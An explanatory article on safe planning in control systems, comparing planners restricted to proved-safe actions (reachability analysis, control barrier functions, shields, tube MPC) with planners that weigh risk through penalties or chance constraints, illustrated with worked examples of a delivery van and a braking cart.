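# Planning with proved-safe actions only versus planning that weighs risk, and what each costs in performance

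## Restricting a planner to proved-safe actions, or letting it weigh risk

A planner is the part of a control system that chooses the next action or sequence of actions. Planners steer driverless cars and warehouse robots, choose paths for Mars rovers, and set the output of heaters and batteries in buildings. When a bad action could injure someone or wreck the machine, engineers keep the planner safe in one of two ways. Restriction, also known as safety by construction, allows only actions that a checking method has proved safe in advance, under stated assumptions. Risk weighting allows some risky actions and makes the planner trade risk against performance, either by penalizing failure or by limiting its probability.

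Each method reduces performance, whether measured in time, reward, money or completed work. A planner restricted to proved-safe actions can't take some fast actions that would have turned out fine. A planner that weighs risk can take many of them, but it will occasionally choose an action that causes an accident.

### The parts of a planning problem

LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* starts with the state, which describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a helicopter. Actions change the state, and so do disturbances, the control engineer's term for events outside the planner's control, such as a gust of wind. A criterion separates good plans from bad ones. It may require only that a plan reach its goal, or that it do so as quickly or cheaply as possible.

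Safety adds failure to this list. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for safe control, treats failure as a set of states that the system must never enter, such as a car being off the highway or a drone having fallen out of the sky. A drone that has not yet crashed may already be flying towards a wall too fast to avoid it. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some course of action still avoids failure forever, or until the task ends. A safe action keeps the system inside that set under every allowed disturbance.

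Restricting a planner to proved-safe actions requires only a list of possible disturbances, while weighing risk also requires their probabilities. Restriction is a form of worst-case analysis, which *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of LaValle's textbook, presents as a contest with an opponent who knows the planned action and responds with the most damaging event available. According to LaValle (2020), in *Sequential Decision Theory*, a worst-case plan works whatever disturbances occur, while a probabilistic plan has the lowest average cost over many runs, even though nobody can predict the outcome of a single run.

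### Proved safe, safe in fact, and possible

In practice nobody can hand a planner the full list of safe actions. A checking method can supply a shorter list, of the actions that passed the check. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation between the lists as a nesting of sets:

A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A

A is the set of all actions the machine can take, A_s(s) is the set of actions that are actually safe in state s, and A_φ(s) is the set of actions for which the check φ returns 1, meaning "verified safe". If φ returns 0, the check failed to establish that the action is safe, but the action may still be harmless.

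Safety checks are designed to err by rejecting safe actions rather than accepting dangerous ones. A typical check deliberately overestimates the reachable set, which is all the states that the action could lead to, because the exact set is usually too hard to compute. The action passes only if the whole enlarged set is safe. Suppose the check draws a box round the curved strip of road that a turning van will sweep, and a bollard stands in one corner of the box. The check rejects the turn even though the van would miss the bollard. A dangerous turn cannot pass, provided that the model behind the check covers everything the real van and its surroundings can do.

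Engineers call a planner conservative when it rejects harmless actions, and enough conservatism makes a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving. They also describe early driverless cars that tried to join a highway in moderate traffic, found no gap they classified as safe, and left by the next exit instead.

### Three routes across town

Suppose a delivery van can cross a town by three routes.

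| Route | Travel time | True chance of failure per trip | Passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | none | yes |
| D | 7 minutes | none | no |
| B | 6 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | no |

Restricting the planner to proved-safe actions sends the van down A, which is 4 minutes slower than B. Any planner that avoids all risk of failure must lose 1 of those minutes, because D, the fastest safe route, is 1 minute slower than B. The van loses the other 3 minutes, the gap between D and A, only because nobody could show that D is safe.

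The same division works for any planning problem. If T stands for the best time available within a set of actions, then

T(proved) − T(all) = [T(safe) − T(all)] + [T(proved) − T(safe)]

which for the van is 10 − 6 = (7 − 6) + (10 − 7). Since each set lies inside the next larger one, neither bracket can be negative.

A more accurate model, better sensors or a faster computer may make it possible to prove D safe, which would recover the 3 minutes without adding danger. But better checking can't recover the remaining minute, because B sometimes fails.

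*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that fits this division closely. It places a safety filter between a learning agent and its environment. The filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if the check fails. A perfect filter steps in exactly when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. With such a filter, the agent can reach the same long-run performance as the best policy that never fails. The theorem's benchmark is D, so the minute between D and B is still lost. Hsu and colleagues add that a perfect filter can't be computed for most robots of practical interest, so some of the 3 minutes is usually lost as well.

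### Putting a price on failure

A planner that weighs risk needs to know how bad a failure is. Suppose the van's owner prices one at 20,000 minutes. The expected cost of a route is then

travel time + chance of failure × price of failure

and B comes to 6 + 20,000/10,000 = 8 minutes. That beats A by 2 minutes. No actual trip costs 8 minutes, of course. Over 10,000 trips B saves 40,000 minutes of driving against A and loses, on average, 20,000 minutes to a single failure. The chance of at least one failure in that time is about 63%.

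Route D shows what a planner can gain by weighing risk, without running any real danger. The planner needs only an estimate of D's risk, not a proof that D is safe. If that estimate is below 1 in 20,000, D's risk-adjusted time is less than 8 minutes and the planner takes it, recovering all 3 minutes that the restricted planner lost for lack of a proof. With a vaguer, more cautious estimate of 1 in 5,000, the risk-adjusted time rises to 11 minutes and D falls behind even A. Poor knowledge of D can therefore hurt both methods, because it can make the safety check fail under restriction and inflate the estimated risk under risk weighting.

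If the true chance of failure on B is instead 1 in 1,000, the true total for B is 6 + 20 = 26 minutes, more than two and a half times that of A, but the planner keeps choosing B because its own total is still 8. The characteristic weakness of risk weighting is that the answer is only as good as the probabilities. Experience corrects them slowly. B beats A only if its true risk is below 1 in 5,000, and ruling out anything higher with 95% confidence takes roughly 15,000 trips without a failure. A thousand such trips are weak evidence, since a route that fails once in 1,000 would produce the same record more than a third of the time. Hsu and colleagues similarly complain that, for driverless cars, the events that matter most for safety are often so unlikely that a statistical assessment misses them.

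How many minutes a failure should count for is also debatable. At 40,000 minutes per failure, A and B tie. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, met a version of this problem with simulated walking robots that had weakened motors, extra loads or less grip. In one of their designs, a fixed penalty during training discouraged choosing routes that the damaged robot could not manage. The best of the four penalty sizes they tried depended on how much risk they were willing to accept.

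A planner restricted to proved-safe actions needs neither the price nor the probabilities. Its characteristic weakness is that the van loses 3 minutes on every trip to avoid a danger on D that does not exist. The proof for A also depends on its assumptions. If it assumes dry roads, it does not apply on an icy morning. *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, another section of LaValle's textbook, lists this as the first difficulty with worst-case planning, where the set of possible events has to include everything that could happen. Each event that engineers add to the set protects against another surprise, but it also makes the planner more conservative by adding a reason to reject an action.

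### Limits on the chance of failure

A chance constraint lies between restriction and a price on failure. It caps the probability of failure and lets the planner optimise freely below the cap. With a cap of 1 in 1,000 per trip, the van takes B. With a cap of 1 in 100,000, B drops out, and the van takes D if its estimated risk fits under the cap and A if it does not. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, the condition is

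P(no failure at any time) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the allowed risk. When δ is zero this becomes the worst-case condition, as long as the assumed probabilities cover every disturbance on the worst-case list. Oh and colleagues describe a similar scale for planners with a budget for the expected cost of failures: a budget of zero allows none at all, and an infinite budget amounts to ignoring safety. For the van, the zero end of either scale is D. The step from D to A comes from the demand for a proof.

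With a cap on risk, the owner doesn't have to assign a numerical penalty to failure, but the planner still depends on its probability estimates. If B fails on 1 in 1,000 trips but the planner estimates 1 in 10,000, B passes a cap of 1 in 5,000. The planner gains nothing by reducing risk further below the cap, so it would accept a risk just under the cap to save one second. The cap's effect also depends heavily on the period it covers. A cap of 1 in 10,000 per second allows a failure on about 3.5% of 6-minute trips.

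Opinions differ on where a nonzero δ is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues would allow it for a robot vacuum cleaner, where uncertainty is high and the stakes are low, but object to it for driverless cars. Krasowski and colleagues also want hard guarantees where a failure would be disastrous. They concede, however, that probabilistic methods fit better when nobody can firmly bound the measurement errors and disturbances, and that safety cannot be proved without a model that covers the real system. A hard guarantee may therefore be unavailable even where a failure would be disastrous.

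### What a fair comparison reports

A comparison of the two methods has to report failures, performance, assumptions, and how often the planner stopped or used a fallback. A fallback is an action known to keep the system safe, such as braking to a halt.

Failure rates alone can mislead, because a planner that declines every mission never fails. Iqbal and Kumar therefore compared how many missions each planner kept at the same risk limit. Each robot could take a direct route, a mixed route or a long detour, or decline the mission. Under the limit, at most 5% of all missions, on average, should end with the planner choosing a route the robot could not reliably complete. A planner that had learned only which route to prefer declined about 32% of missions on a four-legged robot and 57% on a humanoid. Planners that predicted the outcome of every route could switch to the detour instead, and they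 declined 7–8% on the four-legged robot and 35–36% on the humanoid.

The denominator in that limit includes declined missions, so a planner that declined 57% of missions and used up the whole 5% allowance would choose badly on nearly 12% of the missions it accepted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of planning with learned models, that a violation rate has no stable meaning without a stated constraint, time span and denominator. They also warn that an apparent improvement can hide a reliance on frequent safe stops.

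*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports the relevant numbers side by side. The planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block that only a camera could detect. A filter checked each action and braked the ball if it classified the action as unsafe. The filters were learned, with a threshold meant to let through at most 2% of unsafe actions, so they had a statistical guarantee but no strict proof. Each filter received different information.

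| Information available to the filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Braked at least once | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| The exact state, from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| The planner's own summary of the scene | 39% | 61% | 79% | 1% | 3% |
| A summary trained for planning and safety together | 32% | 68% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
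| A separate summary trained for safety alone | 72% | 22% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The collision shares cover all 150 runs, and the other shares cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach its goal. The filter with the jointly trained summary did best on collisions, but it also stopped the ball short in two out of three runs. The filter with the separate safety summary reached as many goals as the planner with no filter, so in this maze requiring safety barely reduced performance in itself. Nearly all of the loss under the two weaker filters came from safe actions that they could not distinguish from unsafe ones. These results come from one maze and one learned model, so they are thin evidence for how large either loss is elsewhere.

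The experiment also shows why assumptions should be reported. Mootz and colleagues set the 2% threshold on data from random actions, but a planner does not act at random, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the runs in the table. Wang and colleagues argue the same about risk limits in general, saying that a 5% budget is meaningful only if violations occur at that rate in use.

Evaluating a planner requires assigning a value to its stops as well as counting them. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describe two ways to score an agent that abstains, using either a penalty or the result of whatever action eventually follows. The penalty might be a few minutes for a van that pulls over and waits, but it could be far more for one that stops in a tunnel. A planner that treats every stop as harmless will stop too often.

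## How a planner is kept to actions proved safe

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 10 m/s. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so if the brakes always deliver 4 m/s², the cart needs 100/8 = 12.5 m to stop. Now suppose the engineers know only that the brakes deliver between 2 and 4 m/s², depending on the load and the floor. To guarantee that the cart stops in time, the planner must assume 2 m/s² and allow 100/4 = 25 m. When the brakes deliver 4 m/s², a planner restricted to proved-safe actions therefore starts braking 12.5 m earlier than it has to.

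### Checking one action

The cart's planner chooses a new action every tenth of a second. It now proposes holding the speed at 10 m/s for the next tenth. To prove this action safe, a checking program needs bounds on the disturbances, in this case the range of braking deceleration, 2 to 4 m/s².

The program then computes the reachable set for the proposed action followed by a fallback, which is full braking. The cart rolls 1 m in the first tenth of a second. After t seconds of braking, it has rolled between 10t − 2t² and 10t − t² metres further, unless it has already stopped. At 2.5 seconds, a cart with the strongest brakes has stopped after 12.5 m, while one with the weakest brakes has gone 18.75 m and is still moving at 5 m/s. By 5 seconds, the cart has stopped in every case, between 12.5 and 25 m from where it began to brake.

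The action passes if every path in the reachable set avoids the wall and ends in a state where the cart can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in front of the wall. Holding 10 m/s therefore passes if the wall is at least 26 m away. It fails at 25.5 m, so the cart brakes.

For the cart, two formulas describe the whole reachable set. For a drone or a robot arm, software encloses the set in simple shapes such as boxes. Krasowski and colleagues report that for most of these shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, though the shapes cannot match every irregular set exactly. Hsu and colleagues warn that a program that checks safety at the instants when the planner acts must also make sure that nothing goes wrong between those instants.

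### Why a short check protects the cart for ever

The check looks only about five seconds ahead, but it keeps the cart safe for as long as it runs. The proof is by induction on the claim that whenever the planner acts, full braking from the cart's current state is safe.

If the cart sets off from rest, braking is safe at the start. Suppose braking is safe from the cart's current state. If the proposed action passes the check, braking will also be safe from every state the cart could be in a tenth of a second later. If the action fails, the cart brakes, and continuing to brake is safe from the next state because braking was safe from the current one. Either way, braking is still safe a tenth of a second later, and by the same reasoning at every later moment.

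Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds for any planner, however risky the actions it proposes, as long as the starting state passes the check and the disturbances stay within their bounds. The machine must always have a fallback available, even if it never uses it.

One application of the theorem is a robot exploring a building without a map. Its safety filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have confirmed is empty. Nothing else in the building moves, so the confirmed space can only grow, and a stopping plan that was safe stays safe. That argument fails once people or vehicles can enter the confirmed space.

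### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure to find the whole safe set at once, whereas the cart's check works forward from one action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game between a player who steers away from failure and an opponent who steers towards it. For two aircraft, failure might mean coming within five miles of each other, with the second aircraft as the opponent.

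Let ℓ(x) be the distance of state x from failure, negative if the system has already failed. Let f(x, u, d) be the next state after action u and disturbance d. In the discrete-time form that Hsu and colleagues give, the computation starts at the end of the period, with V_H(x) = ℓ(x), and goes back one step at a time:

V_k(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

V_k(x) is the smallest distance from failure that the system will reach from step k onwards, if the planner does its best and the disturbances do their worst. As the computation goes further back, V usually stops changing. The safe set then consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, with x made up of its distance from the wall and its speed,

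V = distance − speed²/4

so at 30 m and 10 m/s the cart has 5 m to spare. A safety filter built on V accepts any action that keeps V at zero or above under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the action that makes the worst-case V as large as possible. This is the perfect filter of the previous section, because no larger safe set exists.

A real disturbance, such as wind, does not react to the controls. Bansal and colleagues explain that the opponent may still pick the disturbance d after the action u, because one of the disturbances that could occur will happen to be the worst for that action.

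Computers usually store V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a standard pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. At that speed, a robot could recompute its safe set while moving, for example when the floor becomes slippery. A problem with four variables and 51 grid points per variable took 0.22 seconds. A drone with ten state variables would need about 10¹⁷ points at the same spacing, and the computation would take more than a century even if the time per point stayed the same. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put it at six.

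The grid also introduces small numerical errors. Weekly and Bayen found that the faster, less precise arithmetic needed for real-time use changed the classification of up to 0.1% of grid cells in their four-variable problems. They advise treating a thin band along the edge of the safe set as uncertain.

Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but without a strict proof. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained one for a simulated drone with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate. The network classified states as safe or unsafe, and was wrong about 0.14% of those from which the drone went on to fail and about 20% of those from which it succeeded. They then used a statistical test to certify, with very high confidence, that at most 1% of the states in a slightly smaller set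 lead to failure, which is the kind of limit a chance constraint imposes.

A network can also recover less of the safe set when the scene is crowded. For a drone with ten state variables, the method in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) recovered 99.5% of a reference safe set among sparse obstacles and 79% among dense ones. Between 0.004% and 0.16% of test flights starting from states the method classed as safe still ended in a collision.

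### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes it possible to check an action without computing a reachable set. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved, under mild conditions, that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, extend the condition to the whole set:

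rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. The system may approach the boundary, but must do so more slowly as it gets closer. Some earlier methods did not allow h to decrease anywhere, which would have stopped the cart from using any of its spare distance, even a kilometre from the wall.

For many machines the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action u. A safety filter can then find the permitted action closest to the planner's choice by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly:

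minimize ½‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ∇h · (f₀(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The expression f₀(x) + G(x)u describes how the state changes under action u, and ∇h is the gradient of h.

For the cart, take h = distance − speed²/4, and let u be the braking in m/s². Assume that the cart can deliver any braking up to 2 m/s² exactly as commanded. The condition works out as

u ≥ 2 × (1 − γh/speed)

At 30 m and 10 m/s, h is 5. With γ = 1 per second, the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or more, so if the planner chooses to coast, the quadratic program changes its action from 0 to 1. With γ = 2, the cart may coast. At the boundary, where h = 0, it must brake at 2 m/s² whatever γ is. With a smaller γ, the program overrides the planner earlier, so braking starts sooner and the ride is smoother. The proof by Hsu and colleagues for a planner that acts at intervals requires α(h) to be less than h divided by the interval,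 so γ must be less than 10 per second for this cart.

Barrier functions can also combine a strict safety rule with a flexible performance goal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) does this for adaptive cruise control, where the driver sets a speed but the car must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The quadratic program strictly enforces the distance rule but allows the car to miss the target speed, with a penalty for doing so. If the vehicle ahead is slower than the target speed, the car slows down to keep its distance.

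Finding h is difficult. Ames and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists for any compact set that has a regular boundary and that some controller can keep the system in, but their theorem does not provide the set. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods for constructing barrier functions work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function V is a barrier function where it is smooth, but computing it again requires a grid.

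A poor choice of h can also require an action the actuators cannot produce. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that actuator limits may leave no action that satisfies the barrier condition. If the engineers had designed h for brakes of 4 m/s² and the cart could brake at only 2 m/s², the quadratic program would have no solution at the boundary, 12.5 m from the wall.

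### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance for a system with discrete states and actions. The basic algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not failures, and repeatedly discards states from which the opponent could force a way out:

W_{i+1} = { s in W_i : some action leads only to states in W_i }

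When no more states drop out, the remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows any action that is certain to keep the system inside it.

Suppose a cart moves along a track of squares that ends at a wall. Each turn, it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. A cart right next to the wall with a speed of 2 can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall, and the algorithm discards this state in the first round. A cart with two free squares ahead and a speed of 3 can slow to 2, but it then ends up next to the wall with a speed of 2, so the algorithm discards this state in the second round. A cart with three free squares ahead and a speed of 3 can slow to 2, then 1, then 0 without hitting the wall, so the algorithm keeps this state.

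If engineers know the probability of each outcome, they can replace the opponent with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, set out the calculation for a candidate set Ω and a period of N steps. They start with p_N(s) = 1 inside Ω and work backwards:

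p_j(s) = max_a E[ p_{j+1}(next state) ] for s in Ω, and 0 outside it

The result, p₀(s), is the highest achievable probability of staying in Ω for N steps. The algorithm discards states where p₀ is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until no more states are discarded. If ε is above zero, the shield enforces a chance constraint that covers only N steps at a time.

When the probabilities are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues estimate them from recorded transitions and subtract a margin for statistical error, so that the estimated set is, with high confidence, no larger than the true one. Their guarantee applies to a candidate set chosen independently of the data. They call the result a practical template rather than a certificate if the same data are also used to search for the set or to update the shield during learning.

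Shields work best for small problems. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues built a well-known shield from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". Krasowski and colleagues report that the computation needed to construct this shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of states, and that the computation needed to check actions during use grows exponentially with the length of the rules. Even ten variables with ten possible values each produce ten billion states.

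### Tube model predictive control

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new state. The robust version, tube model predictive control, surrounds the planned path with a tube wide enough to contain every deviation that disturbances could cause. A simple feedback controller corrects deviations to keep the machine inside the tube.

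The planner can then ignore the disturbances and plan a single path, as long as it obeys stricter limits. In the form that Hsu and colleagues describe, the safety filter solves this problem at each step:

minimize ‖û₀ − u_plan‖²

subject to x̂_{k+1} = f(x̂_k, û_k, 0), x̂_k outside F̂, û_k in Û, and x̂_H in Ω̂

The hats mark the planned path and its adjusted limits. F̂ is the failure set enlarged by the width of the tube. Û is the set of actions without those reserved for corrections. The plan must end after H steps in Ω̂, a reduced version of a known safe set. If the problem has no solution at some step, the machine falls back on the rest of its last successful plan.

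The stricter limits mean the cart needs more room to stop. Suppose it can rely on 2 m/s² of braking, reserves 0.5 m/s² of that for corrections, and has a tube that extends half a metre either side of the planned position. The plan can then use only 1.5 m/s² of braking and must end half a metre short of the wall, so the cart needs 100/3 + 0.5 = 33.8 m instead of 25 m.

Tube methods avoid a grid over all states but must solve an optimization problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues write that this often restricts robust versions to linear models when the machine moves fast. Moving obstacles are also a problem because the set in which the plan ends may not stay safe.

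### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Once a check has identified proved-safe actions, the system needs a rule for using the result, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three such rules. Suppose the cart is exactly 26 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². In a tenth of a second the cart would cover 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. With the weakest brakes, it would then need another 26.01 m to stop, which is more than the distance left. The check rejects the action, and the fastest action that would pass is to hold 10 m/s.

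Replacement swaps the rejected action for a proved-safe one, regardless of which action the planner chose. The substitute is usually the fallback, which for the cart is full braking, but it can also be picked at random from the proved-safe actions.

Projection replaces the planner's action a with the closest proved-safe action, so the cart holds 10 m/s. It picks the action â that minimizes dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1, where φ is the safety check. The quadratic program for barrier functions and the tube program both work this way.

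Masking removes the unproved actions before the planner chooses. The cart's planner can choose only actions from full braking to holding the current speed. For a learning agent that samples discrete actions with probabilities π(a|s), masking sets the probability of each unproved action to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.

Replacement needs only one proved-safe action, so it is feasible when there is no time to work out the full set. But if the planner repeatedly proposes actions near the edge of the safe set, the machine can jerk back and forth between the planned action and the fallback. Projection is smoother, but it tends to keep the machine close to the boundary, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Small numerical errors there can also leave the optimization problem without a solution. Masking requires all or a large part of the set of proved-safe actions.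 Finding that set is easy for a short list of discrete actions, which a program can check one by one, but much harder for continuous actions.

### Where conservatism comes from

The distance that the cart needs before it has to brake from 10 m/s depends heavily on what the proof assumes.

| Basis of the guarantee | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes deliver exactly 4 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| Brakes deliver 3 to 4 m/s² | 16.7 m |
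| Brakes deliver 2 to 4 m/s² | 25 m |
| The same, with the distance overestimated in steps of 0.1 seconds | 25.5 m |
| The same, with the distance overestimated in steps of 1 second | 30 m |
| Brakes deliver 2 to 4 m/s², but a person may walk towards the cart at 1.5 m/s | 32.5 m |
| Brakes deliver 2 to 4 m/s², but the fallback uses them at half strength | 50 m |

Wide disturbance bounds double the distance from 12.5 to 25 m. If tests showed that the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s², the distance would fall by 8.3 m. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that learn such bounds from data, including bounds that vary with the state and the action. Data help less when the variation is real. If the floor is sometimes wet, further tests will only confirm the range of 2 to 4 m/s², and the cart needs a sensor that can detect water.

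Bounds learned from data also weaken the proof. If the weakest of 100 test stops reached a deceleration of 3 m/s², the next stop under the same conditions still has about a 1 in 101 chance of being weaker. A guarantee based on the tests alone is therefore statistical, unless engineers add a safety margin they can justify on other grounds.

Overestimated reachable sets add distance even when the bounds are correct. The table's figures of 25.5 and 30 m come from a crude program that assumes the cart keeps its initial speed throughout each time step. Shortening the steps from 1 second to 0.1 seconds removes nine tenths of the error but requires ten times as many steps. More computation therefore reduces the overestimate, at least for small systems.

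The overestimate can be modest for large systems too. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) tested a simulated swarm of six linked drones with 72 state variables in total. Over two seconds of flight, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large in position as the region covered by 100,000 random simulations. Random simulations miss some extreme cases, so the true overestimate was probably smaller. However, the swarm had a convenient structure, and according to the paper, accuracy depends more on such structure as systems grow.

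A proof also needs a fallback at every step, and a weak fallback makes the planner conservative. For example, a cart whose fallback is to brake at half strength to protect its load needs 50 m to stop, although harder braking would stop it in 25 m. Requiring a fallback does not itself reduce performance, since a state with no way of staying safe is unsafe by definition. Performance suffers when the fallback that engineers can verify is worse than the best one available. Hsu and colleagues show that with the best possible fallback and the largest possible safe set to end in, the check becomes a perfect filter.

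Computation can narrow this gap. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the set of states in which a fallback may end, but leaves use on larger systems to future work. Hsu and colleagues also describe systems in which a neural network proposes the fallback and a reachable-set check verifies it before use. A bad proposal makes the machine more cautious but can't make it unsafe, because the check rejects it. Many fallbacks are also needlessly cautious about hidden areas, such as those behind blind corners, because they don't account for what the robot will see as it gets closer.

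Conservatism is hardest to reduce when the planner must allow for hostile opponents. A person walking towards the cart at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in the 5 seconds that the weakest brakes need to stop it, which raises the required distance from 25 to 32.5 m. The person could still walk into the cart after it has stopped, so no distance rules out every contact. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee, such as passive safety, which requires the machine to be at rest if contact occurs.

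In a crowd, assuming the worst of everyone can leave a robot with no permitted movement, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. To avoid this, a planner can assume that people obey traffic rules, or adjust its assumptions to how they have behaved so far. Hsu and colleagues warn that adjusting to observed behaviour usually gives up the permanent guarantee, unless something else limits what people can do. Video of thousands of pedestrians might show that hardly anyone steps in front of a moving cart, but evidence about probabilities doesn't help with a proof that has to cover every possible step.

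## How a planner weighs risk against performance

A planner that weighs risk can put evidence about probabilities to use. Suppose engineers test the cart's brakes and find that the deceleration varies from stop to stop along a normal distribution, with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The cart again travels at 10 m/s. If it starts to brake d metres from the wall, it needs a deceleration of at least 50/d to stop in time, so

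P(crash) = Φ((50/d − 3)/0.3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At 16.7 m, where average braking is just enough, the cart hits the wall on half its stops. More room lowers the risk but makes the cart slow down sooner.

### A penalty for failure

The van's planner added a price for failure to the travel time. In general notation, such a planner solves

minimize E[cost] + λ × P(failure)

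where λ is the price of a failure, 20,000 minutes for the van. For the cart, let every metre of braking room cost one unit. If the owner prices a crash at 1,000 metres of braking room, the total is lowest at 24.1 m, where the cart crashes on about 1 stop in 1,000. If the price is 10,000 metres, the total is lowest at 26.5 m, and the cart crashes on roughly 1 stop in 10,000.

Expected cost ignores how losses are spread. If a failure counts as 20,000 minutes, a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure on each trip has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 2 minutes. A planner that minimizes expected cost will therefore accept a small chance of disaster in return for a small regular saving. That may suit a firm with thousands of vans, whose losses average out, but not a space agency with a single rover. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue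 robot in rubble, which may take a path that ends the mission if it plans only for the average.

An early remedy was to exaggerate large losses. In 1972 Howard and Matheson replaced the expected cost with

(1/κ) log E[exp(κ × cost)]

which, for a small positive κ, is close to the average cost plus κ/2 times its variance. The owner then has to choose κ as well as the price of a failure.

### A limit on failure, solved by finding a price

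A chance constraint replaces the price with a limit δ:

minimize E[cost] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ

A common way to solve this problem brings the price back as a Lagrange multiplier. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses the form

L = E[cost] + λ × (P(failure) − δ)

For any fixed λ, λδ is constant, so minimizing L is the same as planning with a penalty of λ. The solver tries a value of λ, finds the best plan and checks its failure probability. If the probability is above δ, it raises λ, and if the probability is below δ, it lowers λ. For the cart, a limit of 1 in 100 gives a penalty of about 106 metres of braking room per crash, and a limit of 1 in a million gives about 1.2 million metres.

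According to *Vulcan* (2018), a paper on large planning problems with risk limits, this approach has handled problems with up to millions of states. But the planner must plan over the whole problem again for every new value of λ.

Dynamic programming, the usual planning method, needs costs and constraints that add up step by step. Ono, Pavone and colleagues point out in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that the chance of at least one failure during a task is not such a sum. Planners therefore often add up the risks of the individual steps and limit the total, which is never smaller than the chance of at least one failure.

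### How a chance constraint becomes a safety margin

If the uncertainty is normally distributed and enters the constraint linearly, a planner can turn a chance constraint into an ordinary one with a safety margin. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, use the standard result, which in words is

planned value + standard deviation × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) ≤ limit

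The factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations beyond which a probability of only δ remains. It is 2.33 for a risk of 1 in 100 and 4.75 for one in a million. The cart's plan can therefore rely on a deceleration of 3 − 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which gives

d = 50 / (3 − 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ))

| Allowed risk per stop | Braking the plan relies on | Distance needed | Actual risk if the standard deviation is 0.35 |
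|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.30 m/s² | 21.7 m | 1 in 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.07 m/s² | 24.1 m | 1 in 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.88 m/s² | 26.5 m | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.57 m/s² | 31.8 m | 1 in 43,000 |

The proof in the previous section required 25 m, assuming that the brakes always deliver at least 2 m/s². Under the normal model, that assumption fails about 4 times in 10,000. A cart that allows 25 m for each of 1,000 stops a day would therefore hit the wall about three times a week. Reducing the risk to one in a million per stop would take another 6.8 m.

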